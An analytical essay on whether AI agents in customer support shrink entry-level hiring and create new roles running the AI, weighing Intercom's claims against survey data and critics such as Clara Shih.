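Not replacing people who leave protects those who already have support jobs but keeps others from getting them. A team of 25 with 35% annual attrition normally hires about nine people a year, but none during a hiring freeze. In the United States, these jobs usually require a high school diploma and no experience, and most new hires need only two to four weeks of training.

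The payroll data fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, mostly because they hired fewer juniors.

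Beginners may not lose out everywhere. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Ando and colleagues studied online job postings in 110 economies and found that postings for the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to others after the release of ChatGPT. The decline wasn't significantly stronger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

Even after a hiring freeze ends, there are fewer openings than before. If the team of 25 settles at 8 and attrition stays at 35%, it will hire about three people a year instead of nine.

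## New jobs running the AI, and who gets them

Traynor says the companies with fewer openings for representatives are also hiring for better jobs. On Complex Systems he argued that someone has to be responsible for the AI agent, because it depends on documents, scripts and data connections that people supply. He made up a title for the job, "principal support automation specialist", and said there are fewer of these posts but their pay looks "a lot closer to engineering-level salaries".

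Traynor gave no salary figures. The median US software developer earned roughly three times as much as the median customer service representative in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so one of the new jobs could pay far more than support work and still far less than engineering.

Traynor first made the forecast in spring 2023, when he said on Intercom's podcast that by the middle of that year support leaders would be managing bots and the knowledge the bots read. He compared this with companies that used to keep servers in a back room and now rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but still employ people to make sure the setup is secure and fast. The comparison is a good argument that someone must look after the AI agent. It is a weaker argument that many people will be needed, since the cloud provider's staff now do much of the maintenance for thousands of companies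 at once.

Traynor advised people who run support teams to try their customers' questions on ChatGPT, see how good the answers are, and write down what their staff know. He also quoted the author Scott Galloway, who said that AI probably won't take a person's job, but somebody really good at using it probably will.

### What the work consists of

Suppose a shop stops offering free returns. A knowledge manager, who maintains the documents and policies the AI agent uses to answer customers, finds every article that still lists returns as free. Someone writes a rule about how the agent should tell customers and when it may make an exception, and changes the refund Procedure to deduct the return fee. The team then runs simulated conversations, perhaps with a customer who ordered the day before the change.

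After launch, someone reads the conversations the AI agent couldn't resolve and works out whether the problem was an article, a rule or a data connection. A conversation designer shapes how the AI agent talks and when it hands over to a representative, so that an angry customer doesn't have to explain the problem twice.

The team also needs new ways to measure results. Traynor pointed out in 2023 that response time means little when every reply is instant. He suggested that the company could check whether a customer who asks how to add a project then adds one. He also expected teams to test two bots against each other and to review samples of their conversations, as they already do for people.

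Fin's *Support teams are now AI product teams* compares this work to a product manager's job. Writing a Procedure is like designing a feature, and changing one is like releasing an update. Fin calls this work programming in English.

### A way up that isn't management

McKenzie complains that someone in support can do the same job at 22 and at 37. Even if only a fifth of the people on the phones are very good, there are too few management posts for them, so they change departments or leave. Intercom's *The Ticket* similarly says that management and quality checking were the main ways to advance.

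Traynor agreed completely. He said a company can also keep its best representatives by letting them become excellent at automating conversations, a skill he expects to be useful for the next five to ten years.

McKenzie then cited system administrators as a precedent. They keep a company's computers running, and they once had low status even among technical staff. Google renamed the work "site reliability engineering" and put it on the engineering career ladder. McKenzie says this helped raise the standing of perhaps 80–90% of the occupation at most software companies, and he wants the same for support.

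The precedent shows that employers can change how they value a job. But McKenzie described a promotion for almost a whole occupation, whereas Traynor describes a few posts in a shrinking team. If one representative in 25 becomes an automation specialist, the other 24 have the same career ladder as before.

Traynor also hopes support staff will use their new skills outside support. In a talk to customers, published as Fin's *AI is a convergent force*, he said that people in customer service "need to broaden" their mandate and use AI in sales and the rest of the customer relationship. He argued that companies will look for whoever is best at applying AI, and that support teams have had the most practice.

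The support team's head start in running AI agents may not last. In the same talk, Traynor said that some jobs disappear, as elevator operators did, some merge, and others disperse, as typing did when it went from a profession to something everyone does. He also told the audience to assume that in future everyone will be good at getting things done with AI. In that case, running an AI agent could disperse too.

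### Do the jobs exist?

Jobs running the AI already exist at Traynor's own company, Fin. It has split its support organisation into one group that trains and improves the AI agent, another that handles complex cases, and a third that runs operations such as scheduling and quality. Beth-Ann Sher, who wrote the billing help page, is Fin's senior AI knowledge manager, and Fred Walton is its senior conversation designer.

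Fin credits this kind of work with raising its team's resolution rate from 65% to 82% in six months. The team hired a second knowledge manager and a conversation designer, wrote 28 new rules for the AI agent and built eight automated tasks for complex issues. But Fin's average rate across all its customers has also risen since 2023, so better software probably explains part of the gain. It is also unclear when the team made the hires, because Ruth O'Brien, who leads the AI group, said in Intercom's 2023 panel discussion *How AI is creating support roles, not taking them* that the team had already hired a conversation designer that year.

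Intercom cites the 166 interviews behind its headcount figures as evidence from other companies. Its researcher Emiliano Melchiorre, who analysed the interviews, removed the interviewers' words and common English words before an OpenAI model sorted the interviews into six categories.

The model put 137 interviews (83%) in the category for changed responsibilities. Intercom's summary describes these as "new responsibilities or roles", but the category covers any duty that moved between people and AI, so a representative who stopped resetting passwords would count. Only 10 interviews (6%) mentioned a change in team structure or reporting lines. No category counted new posts, although some people described them, with titles such as automation manager or "Fin owner". Removing common words before the analysis may also have caused errors, because standard lists of these words often include "not".

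Intercom's *2026 Customer Service Transformation Report*, a separate survey, reports in its chapter on careers that 45% of teams had added AI duties to job descriptions and 40% said their representatives now focused more on training AI. The chapter's text doesn't give the number of teams. Only 28% of those with mature AI deployments reported spending less time on support volume, so some people may be doing the new work on top of the old.

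The October survey that found few staff cuts also found that 42% of organisations were hiring specialised staff such as AI strategists, conversational AI designers and automation analysts (Gartner, 2025). This is the best independent evidence that the jobs exist well beyond Traynor's customers.

### Are there enough of them?

A company counts towards Gartner's 42% whether it hires one specialist or fifty. On Intercom's 2023 panel, Christian Osmundsen of Deliverect said his company had one person working full-time on AI and automated workflows. Sam Forde of Zapiet, a smaller business, had a part-time role that he expected to become full-time within a year. It was still early, but McCabe predicted "big teams" of people teaching bots in an interview with Sacra that year.

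Fin has publicly described a handful of specialist posts at Traynor's company, which says it avoided more than 100 hires. The AI group is certainly larger than the few people Fin names, but it would have to be very large to make up the difference. Nobody lost a job when the company decided not to make those hires, so this compares numbers of posts rather than what happened to workers.

In the earlier example of a team shrinking from 25 to 16, one full-time specialist would replace one of the nine lost posts. The ratio could be worse at larger companies, because much of the upkeep depends on how many products and policies a company has, not on how many customers ask about them. A company with ten times as many conversations about the same products might lose 90 posts and need only a few more specialists, though extra languages, brands or regulations would add some work.

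Much of the work may never become a separate job. O'Brien said on the panel that front-line representatives would always need to spend some hours a week on it, because they know what customers ask and which answers are hard to explain. At Deliverect, interested representatives joined a committee that checked the AI's suggestions and tested its conversations. This may make a representative's week more varied, but it doesn't create a job for a colleague who lost theirs.

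### Do displaced representatives get them?

Traynor said in 2023 that many of the people best equipped for the new jobs would already be working in support. His company has filled some of these jobs by promoting staff and others by hiring from outside. Sher was already on the team, where she managed the help centre. Fin hired Walton because it wanted dedicated expertise in conversation design.

Most of the people in Intercom's success stories already had senior or specialist jobs. O'Brien had led support for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its report on careers features Robb Clarke of RB2B, who went from head of technical operations to head of AI, and Eric Broulette of Bloomerang, a support leader who became a vice president. These are real promotions, but none shows what happens to front-line representatives when the AI agent takes over the questions they used to answer.

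In *Is AI going to kill customer support jobs?*, Wang describes one worker who started on the front line, resetting passwords at a software company, and now writes Python scripts to route customers' messages. Wang also reviewed 21 support job postings. Nearly three-quarters required experience with AI or automation tools, and more than half required technical skills such as querying databases or troubleshooting connections between programs. The sample is tiny and leans towards technology companies, and Wang runs Assembled, which sells software for managing support teams of people and AI. He doesn't report salaries.

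Those requirements go well beyond the high school diploma and few weeks of training usually needed for US support jobs. Melchiorre also questioned whether representatives who know customers and company policy have the skills to analyse data, find faults in an AI agent and argue for resources from other departments. The work may also go to product managers. Fin says consumer companies with very high support volumes often already have dedicated product teams building their support systems.

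Many employers say they intend to retrain people. Gartner found that 58% of service leaders aim to turn representatives into knowledge management specialists, according to IT-Online. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of organisations planned to move representatives into new positions, while over 80% expected to have fewer representatives within 18 months. So more than half must have expected to do both. But these were only plans, and an organisation that planned to move a single person would count towards the 80%. Gartner (2026) reports that by April 2026, 31% of service leaders had laid off front-line staff because of AI or were planning to by early 2027.

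To find out whether the people who lose their jobs get the new ones, researchers would have to follow individual representatives from one job to the next, which they can't do by surveying managers.

### Clara Shih's objection

Clara Shih is less hopeful than Traynor, saying that the promise of better work for support staff has "primarily not been true". She sees AI displacing workers in customer service, and she described two other possible effects on jobs to Platformer. AI may remove routine tasks and leave people with more valuable work, as she expects for software engineers. Or it may take over the expert tasks, so that almost anyone can do the job and pay falls. Her example is taxi driving after satellite navigation, when drivers no longer needed to know the streets.

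The last possibility is a problem for Traynor's hopes about pay, because an employer has less reason to pay for experience if a copilot lets a newcomer handle difficult cases. Newcomers gained most in the copilot studies, which is consistent with this, although the studies don't show that anyone's pay fell.

Still, Traynor's claim is narrower than the one Shih rejects. He says the new jobs are fewer and can help a company keep its best people. A team that promotes two strong representatives and doesn't replace nine others would fit both his account and hers, since she allowed that the promise had been "a little true". His company's marketing goes further than he does. The title of its 2023 panel, for instance, was about AI creating support roles, not taking them. More recently, the company conceded in Fin's *What if it all goes right?*, an article about Traynor's optimism, that the near term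 "will hold real dislocation".

### Support as a way into software companies

Support has long been a way into a software company for people without specialist skills. McKenzie said that early support staff at startups are often people who would take any job to get in, and Traynor said most people see support as a "front door" to other jobs.

People can still move from support to other departments at Fin, and more than 40 did so in a year. This is good news for them, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that automation work keeps the best people in support. The jobs they left have changed too. Fin's support specialists have become technical support specialists and engineers, and the simple questions that newcomers could learn on now go to the AI agent.

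O'Brien worked in front-line support for a decade before she moved into automation. Someone starting today might struggle to get the same experience. Shih said people need to know a field well to judge what AI produces, and that she doesn't want juniors who just pass its answers along. While at Meta, she took down postings for entry-level jobs because she felt she no longer needed to fill them.

Companies could still train beginners deliberately, for instance by having them check the AI agent's answers alongside someone experienced. Fin already gives representatives time away from customers to improve its documents. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, said on Platformer's podcast that replacing junior employees with AI was one of the dumbest things he had ever heard. But training costs money now and the benefit comes later, perhaps to another employer, so a company trying to shrink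 its support team may leave the training to other companies.

### Can AI do the upkeep?

In 2023 Forde was already wondering whether companies would need a separate person to analyse a bot's performance, since Intercom's software might do it. In May 2026 Intercom announced Operator, a second AI agent that manages its first, Fin. Operator's duties, as Intercom's *Meet Operator* describes them, are largely those of the new jobs: managing help content, building automation and doing the continuing work that determines how well Fin performs.

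Operator became generally available three months later. According to Compare the Cloud's *Fin's Operator AI agent goes generally available after 20,000 improvements*, early customers had used it to write or edit more than 4,300 pieces of help content and make over 10,000 changes to settings. Customers including Synthesia and Road ran 76% of their Fin testing and half of their updates through it. These figures come from the seller and don't show whether the changes improved Fin's answers. Some of this work probably wouldn't have been done otherwise, because nobody would have had time.

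Operator still needs an owner, because a person must approve each change before it takes effect, but it lets one owner look after more. Traynor's account of AI moving from helping with a job to doing all of it could apply to knowledge managers too. Bob Gerrmann, Road's AI Business Process Specialist, said Operator gives his AI team "faster building and less post-launch validation". Checking the AI agent's work after launch was one of the tasks expected to need new staff.

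Setting policy is harder to hand over to the AI. Operator can find every article that mentions free returns and draft the corrections, but someone at the shop still has to decide whether returns should be free. That person may well be a finance or product manager who has never worked in support.
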